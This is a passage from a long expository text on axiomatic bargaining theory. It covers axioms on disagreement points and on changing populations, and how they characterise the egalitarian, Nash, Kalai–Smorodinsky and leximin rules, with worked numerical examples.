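The Nash rule satisfies betweenness, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not, as Hans Peters showed in 1986. In the set below the line from (0, 1) to (1, 1/2), the disagreement points (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/2) both lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome (2/3, 2/3). The point halfway between them leads to about (0.68, 0.66).

The second way also requires that nobody else gain when one person's fallback improves. For three or more people, this requirement excludes both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, though it seems natural if a fallback measures bargaining power.

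To characterise the proportional rules, Rachmilevitch drops anonymity. The monotone path rules then have to be excluded in some other way, and an axiom about moving the disagreement point towards the agreement does this:

F(S, λd + (1 − λ)F(S, d)) = F(S, d) for every λ above 0 and up to 1.

Rachmilevitch calls this a weak convexity axiom. The earlier bent path violates it. That path gives equal gains up to 2 each, then three units to person 2 for every one to person 1, and leads to (3, 5) in the running example. If the fallback moves halfway to that agreement, to (1.5, 2.5), the path starts again from there and leads to (3.6, 4.8). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also violates the axiom, since moving the fallback halfway to its agreement changes the outcome from (6.86, 3.43) to (6.79, 3.47). The Nash rule satisfies it.

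Rachmilevitch credits one argument for the axiom to Dagan, Volij and Winter. Suppose two people take turns making offers, delay leaves both worse off, and they would agree on a* at once. If they learn that the talks will end with a* as the result should they fail to agree within a certain number of rounds, they should still agree on a* at once. But never agreeing now gives them a* after a delay, so the disagreement point has moved towards a*. This supports the axiom only for negotiations in which every round looks like the one before.

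According to the theorem, only the proportional rules satisfy six axioms on strictly comprehensive sets: weak convexity, Pareto optimality, individual rationality, translation invariance, contraction independence and a strict condition that everyone else must lose when one person's fallback improves.

The proof shifts everyone's scale until the outcome is (1, …, 1), then finds a disagreement point q that leads to this outcome in the set where utilities add up to at most n. Suppose a disagreement point d also leads to (1, …, 1), in some set S, but does not lie on the line from q to (1, …, 1). After moving d towards the outcome if necessary, we can compare the two points in the intersection of the two sets. We take the person whose disagreement payoff in d is furthest along the way from q to the outcome, and raise everyone else's until d reaches the line. Each increase lowers that person's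 payoff in the outcome below 1. But the final point lies on the line from q, so weak convexity requires that payoff to be 1, which is a contradiction. Every disagreement point that leads to (1, …, 1) must therefore lie on one line, and the line's direction gives the weights.

### Transfers of bargaining power

The transfer responsiveness axiom requires that if person i's fallback improves (d′ᵢ > dᵢ), person j's gets worse (d′ⱼ < dⱼ) and nobody else's changes, then i does not lose and j does not gain. Economists call a violation of this axiom a transfer paradox.

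The Nash rule violates this for three people. Suppose two workers and an employer negotiate one wage for both workers, so that the feasible points (x, y, z) are those with x + z ≤ 12 and y + z ≤ 12 and no negative coordinates. When the disagreement point is (0, 1, 0), the Nash outcome is about (8.18, 8.18, 3.82). When it changes to (3, 0, 0), the outcome becomes about (8.61, 8.61, 3.39). The second worker gets 0.43 more despite a disagreement payoff that is 1 unit lower, because the first worker's stronger position raises the wage for both.

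Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, adds a limit on what happens to bystanders. Let Δₖ = Fₖ(S, d′) − Fₖ(S, d) be the change in person k's payoff. Strong transfer responsiveness requires, for every person k other than i and j,

Δᵢ ≥ Δₖ ≥ Δⱼ.

One axiom requires that when bargaining power shifts from one person to another, no one else gains more than the person who receives it or loses more than the person who gives it up. For three or more people, the egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies this axiom together with continuity, individual rationality and weak Pareto optimality.

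The proof first uses the axiom to derive a condition on changes in one person's fallback. Suppose person i's fallback rises and person j's falls by a tiny amount. Under the axiom, no bystander may lose more than person j. As the drop in j's fallback shrinks to zero, continuity extends this bound to the case where only person i's fallback changes. Any of the others could have been person j, so they must all lose the same amount.

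Suppose three people divide 12 units, everyone's fallback is 0, and a rule gives them (6, 2, 4). If person 3's fallback rises to 9, only 3 units are left for the other two, so person 1 loses at least 3. Person 2 must lose the same amount but has only 2 units, and would end up below their fallback of 0. In general, whenever gains are unequal, we can raise a third person's fallback so far that somebody with a larger gain loses more than the smallest gain in the group. The rule must therefore give equal gains on strictly comprehensive sets, and continuity extends the result to sets with flat boundaries.

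Bossert's axioms do not include symmetry, translation invariance or contraction independence. Continuity is the only one that relates different feasible sets, and on strictly comprehensive sets continuity in the disagreement point is enough, so the theorem then applies to each feasible set separately. Its equality comes from the bystander condition, which compares one person's change in utility directly with another's. Proportional rules with unequal weights satisfy transfer responsiveness but not the strong version. With weights (2, 1, 1), an improvement in person 3's fallback lowers person 1's utility by twice as much as person 2's. Bossert accepts that the axiom requires comparing utilities between people, and argues that arbitrators make such comparisons all the time.

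With two people there are no bystanders, so the condition restricts nothing and the dictatorial rules satisfy all the listed axioms. Individual rationality is also necessary, because without it a rule could ignore the disagreement point and give everyone the same utility instead of the same gain.

In the wage example, avoiding the transfer paradox has a drawback. The egalitarian outcome moves from (5.5, 6.5, 5.5) to (7.5, 4.5, 4.5), so the second worker loses 2. Yet (7.5, 7.5, 4.5) is feasible and would give that worker 3 more units than the new outcome does, without making anyone worse off. When two people benefit from the same concession, it is unclear why one should not profit from the other's strength.

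### Agreeing before the fallback is known

People often have to negotiate before they know what will happen if the talks fail. If they know the feasible set S but the disagreement point will be either d or d′, they can settle now on the basis of the expected disagreement point, or wait and settle later. Thomson and Chun (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, require that nobody prefer to wait. This axiom, disagreement point concavity, is

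F(S, αd + (1 − α)d′) ≥ αF(S, d) + (1 − α)F(S, d′) for every α between 0 and 1,

where the inequality holds for each person.

Suppose person 1's fallback in the running example is 0 or 3, with equal probability, and person 2's is 0. Under the egalitarian rule, waiting to learn the fallback leads to (4.5, 4.5) or (6.6, 3.6), with an average of (5.55, 4.05). Settling now from the average fallbacks, (1.5, 0), leads to (5.625, 4.125), which is better for both. Now suppose person 1's fallback is 0 and person 2's is equally likely to be 0 or 4. Under the Nash rule, waiting leads to (6, 4) or (3, 5), so person 2 expects 4.5. Settling now from the average fallbacks, (0, 2), gives person 2 only 4, so person 2 would rather wait.

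Together with a few mild conditions, concavity characterises the proportional rules. To see why, suppose there are two people and the rule is weakly Pareto optimal, individually rational, and ignores agreements that leave somebody below d. When d is close to a straight edge of S, only that edge then affects the outcome. A weighted sum of the two utilities is constant along the edge, so the inequality in the axiom cannot be strict for either person, and the outcome changes linearly with d. Both gains are zero when d is on the edge, so the gains near it must always be in the same proportion.

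Concavity also rules out different directions for two edges of the same feasible set. A concave function never rises above the straight-line continuation of its values in any one region, so from any disagreement point, nobody can get more than they would by following either edge's direction to that edge's line. Under the Nash rule, the two directions in the running example are (3, 1) and (3, 2). From (0, 0) they lead to (9, 3) and (6, 4), so concavity would allow at most (6, 3), which both people could improve on. Two different directions always produce a conflict of this kind from some disagreement point. Since any two slopes can occur in the same feasible set, the direction has to be the same everywhere.

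The result depends on convexity. Bossert gives a nonconvex example, the set of points that lie below (1, 2) or below (2, 1). The egalitarian rule picks (2, 1) from d = (1/2, −1/2) and (1, 2) from d = (−1/2, 1/2), but only (1, 1) from the point halfway between, so both people would rather wait to learn which disagreement point applies. Bossert's own theorem holds with or without convexity.

Bossert and Peters (2021), in *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem*, weaken Thomson and Chun's axiom and still obtain exactly the proportional rules, so the characterisation does not need full concavity. Other weakenings admit the Nash rule. One requires only that settling now give each person at least the smaller of the two payoffs they could get by waiting, which the Nash rule satisfies for two people because it is continuous and satisfies betweenness. Chun (2021), in *Axioms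 concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, likewise characterises a family of "linear" rules that contains the egalitarian, leximin and Nash rules. Equality is therefore favoured by the requirement that nobody's expected payoff rise by waiting, rather than by uncertainty about the fallback alone.

### Judging by the worst case

Concavity assumes that people know the probabilities and care about averages. In their 1999 paper, Bossert and Peters make neither assumption. The group knows only that the disagreement point will be d or e, and each person judges a rule by the smaller of the gains it would give them in the two cases. A rule F is maximin efficient if no feasible points x and y exist with

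min{xᵢ − dᵢ, yᵢ − eᵢ} > min{Fᵢ(S, d) − dᵢ, Fᵢ(S, e) − eᵢ} for every person i.

Here x is the agreement for d and y is the agreement for e. The axiom takes each person's minimum across cases, so it does not compare utilities between people.

The Nash rule is not maximin efficient. Suppose the disagreement point in the running example is either (3, 0) or (0, 2). The Nash gains are (4.5, 3) in the first case and (6, 2) in the second, so the worst gains are 4.5 for person 1 and 2 for person 2. If the group instead agreed on (8.25, 2.5) in the first case and (4.8, 4.4) in the second, the gains would be (5.25, 2.5) and (4.8, 2.4), and the worst gains would rise to 4.8 for person 1 and 2.4 for person 2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is not maximin efficient either, with gains of about (4.91, 2.73) and (5.14, 2.29).

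Strict comprehensiveness lets the group make this kind of trade whenever one case is worse for some people and the other is worse for others. In each case, the group shifts utility towards the people for whom that case is worse. A maximin efficient rule must therefore make one case at least as good as the other for everybody, so all the gains it awards in a given set S lie on one monotone path.

The converse also holds, so a rule is maximin efficient if and only if it is a generalised monotone path rule. Such a rule assigns a path to each feasible set, starts the path at the disagreement point and follows it to the boundary. It may use equal gains for one set and weights of three to one for another. Some of these rules leave people below the disagreement point.

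Bossert and Peters add an invariance axiom to obtain ordinary monotone path rules, which use one path for all sets. If the possible gains for people who accept nothing below their fallback are the same in two problems, the rule must award the same gains in both. The proof intersects two sets with straight boundaries. The possible gains in the intersection match those in the first set near one edge and those in the second near the other. Since the intersection has only one path, the two sets must share it.

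As in Kalai's theorem, equality comes only from adding symmetry. The pessimism is essential, because if people judge a rule by their best case instead, no rule is efficient. The group can always favour some people in one case and the rest in the other.

### Which rules satisfy which axioms

| Axiom | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better fallback never hurts its owner | yes | yes | yes |
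| A better fallback always helps its owner | yes | no | yes |
| Disagreement betweenness | yes | yes | no |
| Weak convexity | yes | yes | no |
| Transfer responsiveness, three or more people | yes | no | no |
| Strong transfer responsiveness, three or more people | yes | no | no |
| Disagreement point concavity | yes | no | no |
| Maximin efficiency | yes | no | no |

The entries apply to convex, strictly comprehensive sets.

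Bossert suggests that these axioms are easier to test in experiments than axioms about the feasible set, since an experimenter can change a fallback payment without changing anything else. Anbarci and Feltovich (2011), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, ran such experiments with two bargaining games. Agreements varied with the disagreement payoffs, but subjects reacted less to changes in either their own or their opponent's fallback than the theory predicts for risk-neutral people. Risk aversion could not explain this, but concern for the other person's payoff could. The results support the direction of disagreement point monotonicity but give little help in choosing between rules, because when two risk-neutral people divide a fixed sum, the egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all add half a unit to a person's payoff for each extra unit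 of that person's fallback.

All of these axioms also assume that the group, or its arbitrator, knows how the fallbacks have changed. Van Damme and Lang (2025), in *Two-person bargaining when the disagreement point is private information*, study two people who each know only their own disagreement payoff. If the boundary of the feasible set is a straight line, no procedure that always reaches an efficient agreement can make a person's expected utility depend on that payoff, because anyone who could get more by having a better fallback would exaggerate it. Here, an arbitrator can apply the egalitarian rule only by finding out the fallbacks independently.

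## What follows when the number of people changes?

The axioms so far all concern a fixed group of people. But a new partner can join a firm, an unknown heir can turn up after a family has divided an estate, and a member of a group can take an agreed share and leave. William Thomson began to study such changes systematically in the early 1980s, and his work led to characterisations of the egalitarian rule without axioms about growing feasible sets.

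The model assumes an infinite pool of potential people, any finite group of whom may face a bargaining problem. The disagreement point is always the origin. Feasible sets are closed, bounded, convex and comprehensive, contain no negative payoffs, and include a point at which everyone gains. A rule now picks an outcome for every problem that any finite group may face.

### Population monotonicity

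Suppose a group P grows into a larger group Q with feasible set T. Let S be the set of payoffs that the members of P can reach in T when the newcomers get nothing. Because T is comprehensive, S also includes everything P could reach while the newcomers get something. Population monotonicity requires that

Fᵢ(T) ≤ Fᵢ(S) for every person i in P.

If newcomers do not add to the options of those already present, population monotonicity requires that none of the original members gain from their arrival. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a chapter of a book by Thomson and Terje Lensberg, presents this as solidarity. The newcomer's claim is as legitimate as anyone else's, and meeting it usually leaves someone worse off, so no original member should gain while others lose. In the literature on games with transferable utility, as in *Population monotonicity and egalitarianism*,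 the term means the opposite, that nobody loses when players join. That requirement makes sense when newcomers bring extra value.

Thomson (1985), in *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population*, accepts that newcomers often bring resources. The standard motivation for the axiom is the division of a fixed bundle of goods among more people, and he argues that this special case is enough to show important differences between rules.

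For example, suppose persons 1 and 2 face the set with corners (0, 0), (9, 0), (4.5, 4.5) and (0, 6), where the egalitarian and Nash rules both pick (4.5, 4.5). Person 3 then arrives, and the new feasible set is the smallest convex and comprehensive set that contains the old one and the point (5, 4, 1). The pair could already reach (5, 4), so person 3's arrival gives them no new options.

The Nash rule now picks (5, 4, 1), so person 1 gains half a unit from the arrival and person 2 loses half a unit. Person 2 loses because person 3 can get a full unit only if person 2 drops to 4. The first two payoffs can add up to 9, so person 1 can then move up to 5.

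The egalitarian rule picks (1, 1, 1), since person 3 can get at most 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves from (5.4, 3.6) to (5.4, 3.6, 0.6), so persons 1 and 2 neither gain nor lose. Leximin picks (5, 4, 1), as the Nash rule does, and violates population monotonicity for the same reason.

### Thomson's theorem

The first theorem is from Thomson's *Problems of fair division and the Egalitarian solution* (1983). On the domain above, the egalitarian rule is the only rule that satisfies weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, contraction independence, continuity and population monotonicity. It is population monotonic because, if it gives everyone in the larger group t, the members of P could also have t each on their own, so it gives them at least t in S.

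The uniqueness proof adds people until symmetry determines the outcome. Let F satisfy the axioms, and take the running example S with corners (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6), where the egalitarian outcome is (4.5, 4.5). Add a third person and consider all non-negative payoffs that sum to at most 13.5. This problem is symmetric, so F gives (4.5, 4.5, 4.5).

Let T be the smallest convex and comprehensive set that contains (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) and every point of S with 0 added for person 3. No point of S has a sum above 12, so T lies inside the symmetric problem, and by contraction independence F also picks (4.5, 4.5, 4.5) from T. The points of T that give person 3 nothing are exactly the points of S. By population monotonicity, persons 1 and 2 must therefore each get at least 4.5 in S, so F picks (4.5, 4.5), the only point of S that gives them both that much.

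In general, the proof needs a group large enough that the egalitarian payoff times the number of people is at least the largest total in S. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (120, 0) and (0, 6), the group needs at least 21 people. If the boundary has a flat stretch at the egalitarian point, the argument shows only that F gives nobody less than the egalitarian rule does. Continuity then implies that F is egalitarian here too, because we can approximate S by strictly comprehensive sets, on which we already know F is egalitarian.

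The Nash rule satisfies every axiom except population monotonicity, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies all but contraction independence. Continuity is also necessary, since without it a rule could use leximin for pairs and the egalitarian rule for all other groups. This hybrid is population monotonic because leximin never gives either member of a pair less than the egalitarian rule does.

*Truncated Egalitarian and Monotone Path Solutions* (Thomson, 1983) describes two further families of rules. Without symmetry, the rules for groups of more than two are essentially the monotone path rules. Without weak Pareto optimality, they are the truncated egalitarian rules, which give everyone an equal amount up to a cap. With a cap of 3, the outcome in the running example is (3, 3). The cap may fall but not rise as the group grows, because a higher cap could let the original members gain from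 an arrival. For pairs, both lists of axioms also allow some other rules. *Truncated Leximin solutions* (Driesen, 2016) notes that homogeneity and strong individual rationality together can replace weak Pareto optimality in the theorem. Homogeneity excludes any positive cap, because the cap would stay the same when all utilities double, and strong individual rationality excludes a cap of zero.

As in Kalai's theorem, equality follows from symmetry, but the symmetric problem now involves people who may never exist. In the running example, two people must divide equally because of what the rule would do if they shared 13.5 units with a third person whose utility is comparable with theirs. If the pool contained only two people, this step would be impossible, and the Nash rule would satisfy all five axioms. The argument is strongest for an institution that expects its membership to change and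 wants one rule for groups of every size.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky counterpart

Thomson proved a parallel theorem for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, also from 1983. According to the abstract, it is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance, continuity and population monotonicity. The Pareto axiom has to be the weak one, because the plain Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome can leave gains unused when there are three or more people. According to *Population Monotonicity and the Egalitarian solution* (1989), another chapter of Thomson and Lensberg's book, the axioms for the maximin rule differ only in having contraction independence in place of scale invariance.

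For two people, the proof needs one newcomer. Rescale the running example so that its ideal point is (1, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is (4/7, 4/7). Let T be the smallest convex and comprehensive set that contains (4/7, 4/7, 4/7) and three copies of S, one for persons 1 and 2, one for persons 2 and 3, and one for persons 3 and 1. T stays the same if person 1 takes the place of person 2, 2 that of 3, and 3 that of 1, so by anonymity F gives all three the same amount. The coordinates of any point in the copies sum to at most 7/6, which is less than the sum of 12/7 at (4/7, 4/7, 4/7), so by weak Pareto optimality that amount is 4/7. The points of T at which person 3 gets nothing form exactly S for the other two. By population monotonicity, F gives each of them at least 4/7 in S, and the only such point in S is (4/7, 4/7).

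The copies fit together because all the ideal payoffs are equal after rescaling. Without scale invariance this step would fail, so the symmetric problem has to come from contraction independence instead. Population monotonicity does not favour equal gains over equal fractions of the ideal gains. As in the theorems about growing feasible sets, the choice between them depends on whether one is willing to compare units of utility between people.

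### What solidarity costs

In the arrival example, persons 1 and 2 each lose 3.5 units under the egalitarian rule when person 3, who can use at most 1 unit, arrives. At the outcome (1, 1, 1), persons 1 and 2 could gain 4 and 3 units respectively without any loss to person 3.

Population monotonicity alone does not require so much waste, because the outcome (4.5, 4.2, 0.9) is feasible and Pareto optimal, and neither original member gains from the arrival. The waste comes from combining it with the other axioms, especially contraction independence and symmetry.

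However, no symmetric rule can satisfy both full Pareto optimality and population monotonicity. Suppose three people can each get at most 10, persons 1 and 2 can get at most 16 between them, and persons 1 and 3 at most 10. If only persons 1 and 2 are present, symmetry and weak Pareto optimality give them 8 each. If only persons 1 and 3 are present, they get 5 each. By population monotonicity, the three together get at most (5, 8, 5). But (5, 10, 5) is feasible, so person 2 could have at least 2 more units without anyone losing.

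Person 2 got only 8 because person 1 was competing for the same 16 units. When person 3 arrives and pushes person 1 down to 5, some of those units become free, but under solidarity person 2 cannot take them. This seems hard to justify if person 1's loss is the same either way. A defender could reply that person 2 should not profit from someone else's bad luck, but the rule then wastes the benefit instead of passing it on to those who lost. The egalitarian rule goes further than the axiom requires and picks (5, 5, 5).

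On strictly comprehensive sets, the egalitarian rule is not wasteful in the formal sense, but a similar objection remains. In some strictly comprehensive sets close to the one in the arrival example, person 3 could give up a hundredth of a unit to raise the others by several units each, and the egalitarian rule still does not allow it.

The conflict between the Nash rule and solidarity also depends on which utility sets can arise. In *Monotonicity and competitive equilibrium in cake-cutting*, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai study the division of a heterogeneous resource, such as land, among people who value its parts differently. Common division rules violate monotonicity in this setting, but the Nash rule, which maximises the product of utilities, satisfies it both when the resource grows and when people arrive. Someone who divides only resources of this kind therefore does not need the egalitarian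 rule to ensure solidarity.

### Consistency

A group can also shrink after it has reached an agreement. Consistency, which Lensberg calls stability, requires that the remaining members have no reason to reopen the division. Let x be the outcome for a group Q with feasible set T. Fix the payoffs of some members at their levels in x, and let S be the set of payoffs still possible for the others. If S is a proper bargaining problem, F must give the others the same payoffs in S as in x.

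Lensberg's *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare* (1985) illustrates the axiom with a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who ask an arbiter to divide the payment for a house. The bricklayer finishes first, collects the agreed share and leaves. The carpenter then demands a larger part of what remains. If the arbiter's rule is inconsistent, the arbiter may have to side with the carpenter against the original ruling.

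In the arrival example, suppose person 3 takes the agreed payoff and leaves.

| Rule | Before person 3 arrives | With person 3 | Persons 1 and 2 after person 3 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (4.5, 4.5) | (1, 1, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Nash | (4.5, 4.5) | (5, 4, 1) | (5, 4) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (5.4, 3.6) | (5.4, 3.6, 0.6) | (5.21, 3.79) |
| Leximin | (4.5, 4.5) | (5, 4, 1) | (5, 4) |

The Nash rule is consistent because fixing some payoffs only divides the product it maximises by a constant. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, fixing person 3's payoff lowers the ideal payoffs of the other two by different proportions, so person 2 would reopen the division.

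The axiom goes back to John Harsanyi, who applied it to pairs in 1959. If the usual two-person rule would divide two group members' joint share differently from the group's agreement, one of them would reject the agreement. Harsanyi showed that if the Nash rule is used for all two-person problems, then under this condition and continuity it must also be used for all larger ones.

Lensberg characterised the Nash rule without assuming it for pairs. He proved that, with an infinite pool of people, it is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance and consistency. These are Nash's axioms, except that anonymity is slightly stronger than his symmetry axiom and consistency replaces contraction independence, the axiom that critics had objected to most. Pareto optimality can be weakened to the requirement that a person bargaining alone gets the maximum, because consistency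 then gives each person everything still available when the other payoffs are fixed.

The proof, like Thomson's, embeds a two-person problem in a larger symmetric one. Rescale S so that its Nash outcome is (1, 1), and suppose first that the boundary is straight from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.5). Add a third person and build a problem T from three copies of S. In each copy, a different person gets exactly 1 and the other two face S. Payoffs in T never sum to more than 3, so anonymity and Pareto optimality give (1, 1, 1). Fixing person 3's payoff at 1 leaves exactly S, so consistency gives (1, 1) for S.

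If the straight stretch is shorter, lotteries between the copies add points to the slice that should equal S. Using more people prevents this, and 11 are enough when the stretch extends only 0.1 from (1, 1) in each coordinate. For a boundary with a corner at (1, 1), Lensberg adds one more person and uses the straight cases to exclude every other outcome.

This version depends on the infinite pool. Suppose there are only three potential people, and consider the problem given by the smallest convex and comprehensive set that contains (1, 1, 1) and (1.5, 1.5, 0). The Nash rule picks (1, 1, 1), but every point on the segment between the two also passes the consistency test. Let a rule pick the midpoint (1.25, 1.25, 0.5) in this problem, do the same in relabelled and rescaled copies of it, and follow Nash everywhere else. This rule satisfies all four axioms, but it is not continuous. Lensberg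 shows that with continuity as an added axiom, the theorem holds for any pool of at least three people, even if consistency applies only to pairs.

Without scale invariance, a rule satisfies consistency for pairs, Pareto optimality and continuity exactly when it maximises a sum f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), where each fᵢ is an increasing function and the sum is strictly quasi-concave (which keeps the maximum unique). Symmetry makes these functions the same for everyone. If we also require homogeneity, the rule maximises the sum of −xᵢ^(−ρ)/ρ for some ρ above −1, or the product of payoffs when ρ = 0. Larger values of ρ give more priority to people with low payoffs, and the maximin criterion is the limit as ρ goes to infinity.

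Every rule in this family picks (4.5, 4.5) before person 3 arrives and (5, 4, 1) afterwards. So person 1 gains from the arrival, however much priority the rule gives to the worst off.

### Weakening consistency

The egalitarian rule is not consistent, but when it fails, the people who remain never lose. In the example, persons 1 and 2 move from (1, 1) to (4, 4) after person 3 leaves. Thomson's *Monotonicity, stability and egalitarianism* (1984) uses a weaker axiom, weak stability, that allows such gains. *Population Monotonicity, Weak Stability, and the Egalitarian solution* (1989) defines it as requiring that nobody in the remaining group get less in the reduced problem than under the original agreement. The egalitarian rule is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, continuity and population monotonicity.

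Contraction independence is therefore unnecessary if renegotiation within a subgroup never hurts any of its members. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails this weak axiom, since person 1 drops from 5.4 to 5.21 in the table. The Nash rule satisfies it but is not population monotonic. Full consistency would be too strong because, given that a person alone gets the maximum, it implies Pareto optimality, which no symmetric and population monotonic rule satisfies. On strictly comprehensive sets, the weak and full axioms coincide for weakly Pareto optimal rules.

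The weak axiom is a natural requirement for an agreement that nobody will revisit, but it is less convincing if people renegotiate. Suppose the three people agree on (1, 1, 1) and person 3 leaves with 1. The other two then agree on (4, 4). If person 2 leaves with 4, person 1 can move up to 5. The final payoffs are (5, 4, 1), which is the leximin outcome, and person 1 has gained from person 3's arrival after all. An arbitrator who wants solidarity in final payoffs would have to forbid person 1's move from 4 to 5, although it makes nobody worse off.

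## How is leximin, the efficient form of the rule, characterised?

Suppose persons 1 and 2 can divide 6 units between them in any way, and person 3 can get at most 1 unit whatever the others do. The feasible set then consists of all non-negative payoffs with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and x₃ ≤ 1. The egalitarian rule picks (1, 1, 1), because person 3 can get no more. This leaves 4 units unused, although persons 1 and 2 could share them without reducing person 3's payoff. Leximin picks (3, 3, 1).

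Weak Pareto optimality allows the waste, since no feasible outcome gives all three people more than 1. The egalitarian rule violates full Pareto optimality, so Kalai's theorem no longer applies under that axiom, and a characterisation of leximin needs other axioms.

### Raising, freezing and continuing

Leximin ranks outcomes by their smallest payoff, then by their second smallest, and so on. On convex, comprehensive sets with the disagreement point at the origin, a step-by-step procedure that Driesen describes leads to the same outcome:

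1. Raise everyone's payoff equally until the group reaches the boundary of the feasible set.
2. Freeze the payoff of each person who cannot get more without someone else getting less.
3. Raise the remaining people equally until they are blocked again, and repeat until everyone is frozen.

In the example, the first round ends at (1, 1, 1) and freezes person 3. The second raises persons 1 and 2 to 3 each and freezes both. The arrival example of the previous section, which extends the old set of persons 1 and 2 by the point (5, 4, 1), needs three rounds, which freeze person 3 at (1, 1, 1), person 2 at (4, 4, 1) and person 1 at (5, 4, 1).

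The procedure works because the set is convex. If one improvement gives person 1 more and another gives person 2 more, the outcome halfway between them gives both more. Everyone not yet frozen can therefore always rise together, and each round freezes at least one more person, so a group of n people needs at most n rounds.

### Why strong monotonicity has to go

In the rectangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), a Pareto optimal rule must pick (2, 1). If the set grows to have corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2), it becomes symmetric, so a symmetric and Pareto optimal rule must pick (1.5, 1.5). Person 1 loses half a unit because the group gained options, which violates strong monotonicity, so no rule can be Pareto optimal, symmetric and strongly monotonic.

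Dropping symmetry would not help. The larger set also contains the rectangle under (1, 2), from which a Pareto optimal rule picks (1, 2). Strong monotonicity would then require the rule to give each person at least 2 in the larger set, which is not feasible.

Pareto optimality and strong monotonicity conflict because the boundary of a bargaining set can have flat stretches. On strictly comprehensive sets, which have none, the egalitarian rule satisfies both axioms. A characterisation of leximin therefore needs a monotonicity axiom that lets person 1 lose when the rectangle grows but still forces equal gains wherever they are efficient.

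### Imai's theorem

Imai's theorem, the earliest of these, characterises the efficient form of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which applies leximin to each person's gain as a fraction of their ideal gain. Driesen (2012), in *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution*, restates it for a fixed group of two or more people. Feasible sets are closed and convex, contain the disagreement point 0 and a point at which everyone gains, and are bounded above the disagreement point, though they may include outcomes that leave people with less than 0. On this domain, the rule is the only one that satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, scale invariance and two further axioms.

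One of them is contraction independence restricted to sets with the same ideal point. The other is individual monotonicity in the following form. Let S₋ᵢ be the set of payoffs that the people other than i can reach in S without anybody exceeding their ideal payoff. Then

if T lies inside S and S₋ᵢ = T₋ᵢ, then Fᵢ(S) ≥ Fᵢ(T).

When the rectangle grows, person 2's highest payoff rises from 1 to 2, so the axiom lets person 1 lose.

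The three-person example shows how the proof works. Dividing each payoff by that person's ideal payoff turns the constraints into x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₃ ≤ 1. Let S be the set of payoff vectors satisfying these constraints, together with everything below them. The highest equal payoff in S is 1/2.

Let B be the set of all points with no coordinate above 1 and a sum of at most 3/2. B is symmetric, so F picks (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) from it. Let C be the part of S inside B. C contains (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and has the same ideal point as B, so by the restricted form of contraction independence, F also picks (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) from C.

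S is larger than C. It contains (1, 0, 1), for example, whose coordinates add up to 2. But persons 1 and 3 can also get 1 each in C if person 2 falls to −1/2. Similarly, any payoffs two people can reach in S are available to them in C if the third gives up enough. Individual monotonicity therefore applies to each person in turn, so F gives everyone at least 1/2 in S. Persons 1 and 2 have at most 1 between them, so they get exactly 1/2 each, and by Pareto optimality person 3 gets 1. In the original units, the payoffs are (3, 3, 1).

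This argument settles every three-person problem, because the first round always freezes at least two people. Suppose it froze only person 3, at a level t. Some feasible outcome would then give persons 1 and 2 more than t while person 3 kept t. If t is below person 3's ideal payoff, a lottery that puts a small weight on person 3's best outcome would give all three more than t, so the round would not have stopped at t. If t equals person 3's ideal payoff, everyone has their ideal payoff, because rescaling makes these equal, and nobody can gain.

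With four or more people, several can still be free after the first round, and Pareto optimality does not determine how they divide what is left. Imai's proof therefore constructs a new set for each round. The set holds the frozen people's total payoff at its current level and is symmetric among the others, so anonymity gives them equal payoffs.

Without Pareto optimality, the plain Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would also satisfy the axioms. The Nash rule would do so without individual monotonicity, and leximin of raw gains would do so without scale invariance. Leximin of raw gains and Imai's rule agree in the example only because persons 1 and 2 have the same ideal payoff. If the constraint is x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 6 instead, leximin of raw gains picks (2, 2, 1), and Imai's rule picks (3, 1.5, 1), where persons 1 and 2 each get half of their ideal payoff.

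*Proportional concessions and the leximin solution* (2012) returns to Imai's rule with a different axiom, which requires that nobody benefit when everyone makes concessions in proportion to their ideal payoffs. Suppose everyone in the original example gives up all claims above 80% of their ideal payoff. The caps are then 4.8, 4.8 and 0.8, and the outcome moves from (3, 3, 1) to (3, 3, 0.8). Only person 3's payoff was above its cap, and the 0.2 that person 3 loses does not go to anyone else.

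### Leximin of raw gains

Four other theorems concern raw gains and do not use scale invariance, so equality has to come from comparing utilities directly, as in Kalai's theorem.

Chun and Peters (1988), in *The lexicographic egalitarian solution*, characterise the rule for any number of people by Pareto optimality, anonymity and restricted monotonicity with respect to additional resources. *Lexicographic monotone path solutions* (1989), which studies asymmetric versions for two people, explains the restriction. Monotonicity has to hold only if the agreement is an interior Pareto optimal point, because such an agreement counts as "natural" or "unforced". In the rectangle, (2, 1) is the only Pareto optimal point, so the agreement there is forced and person 1 has no claim to keep a utility of 2 when the set grows.

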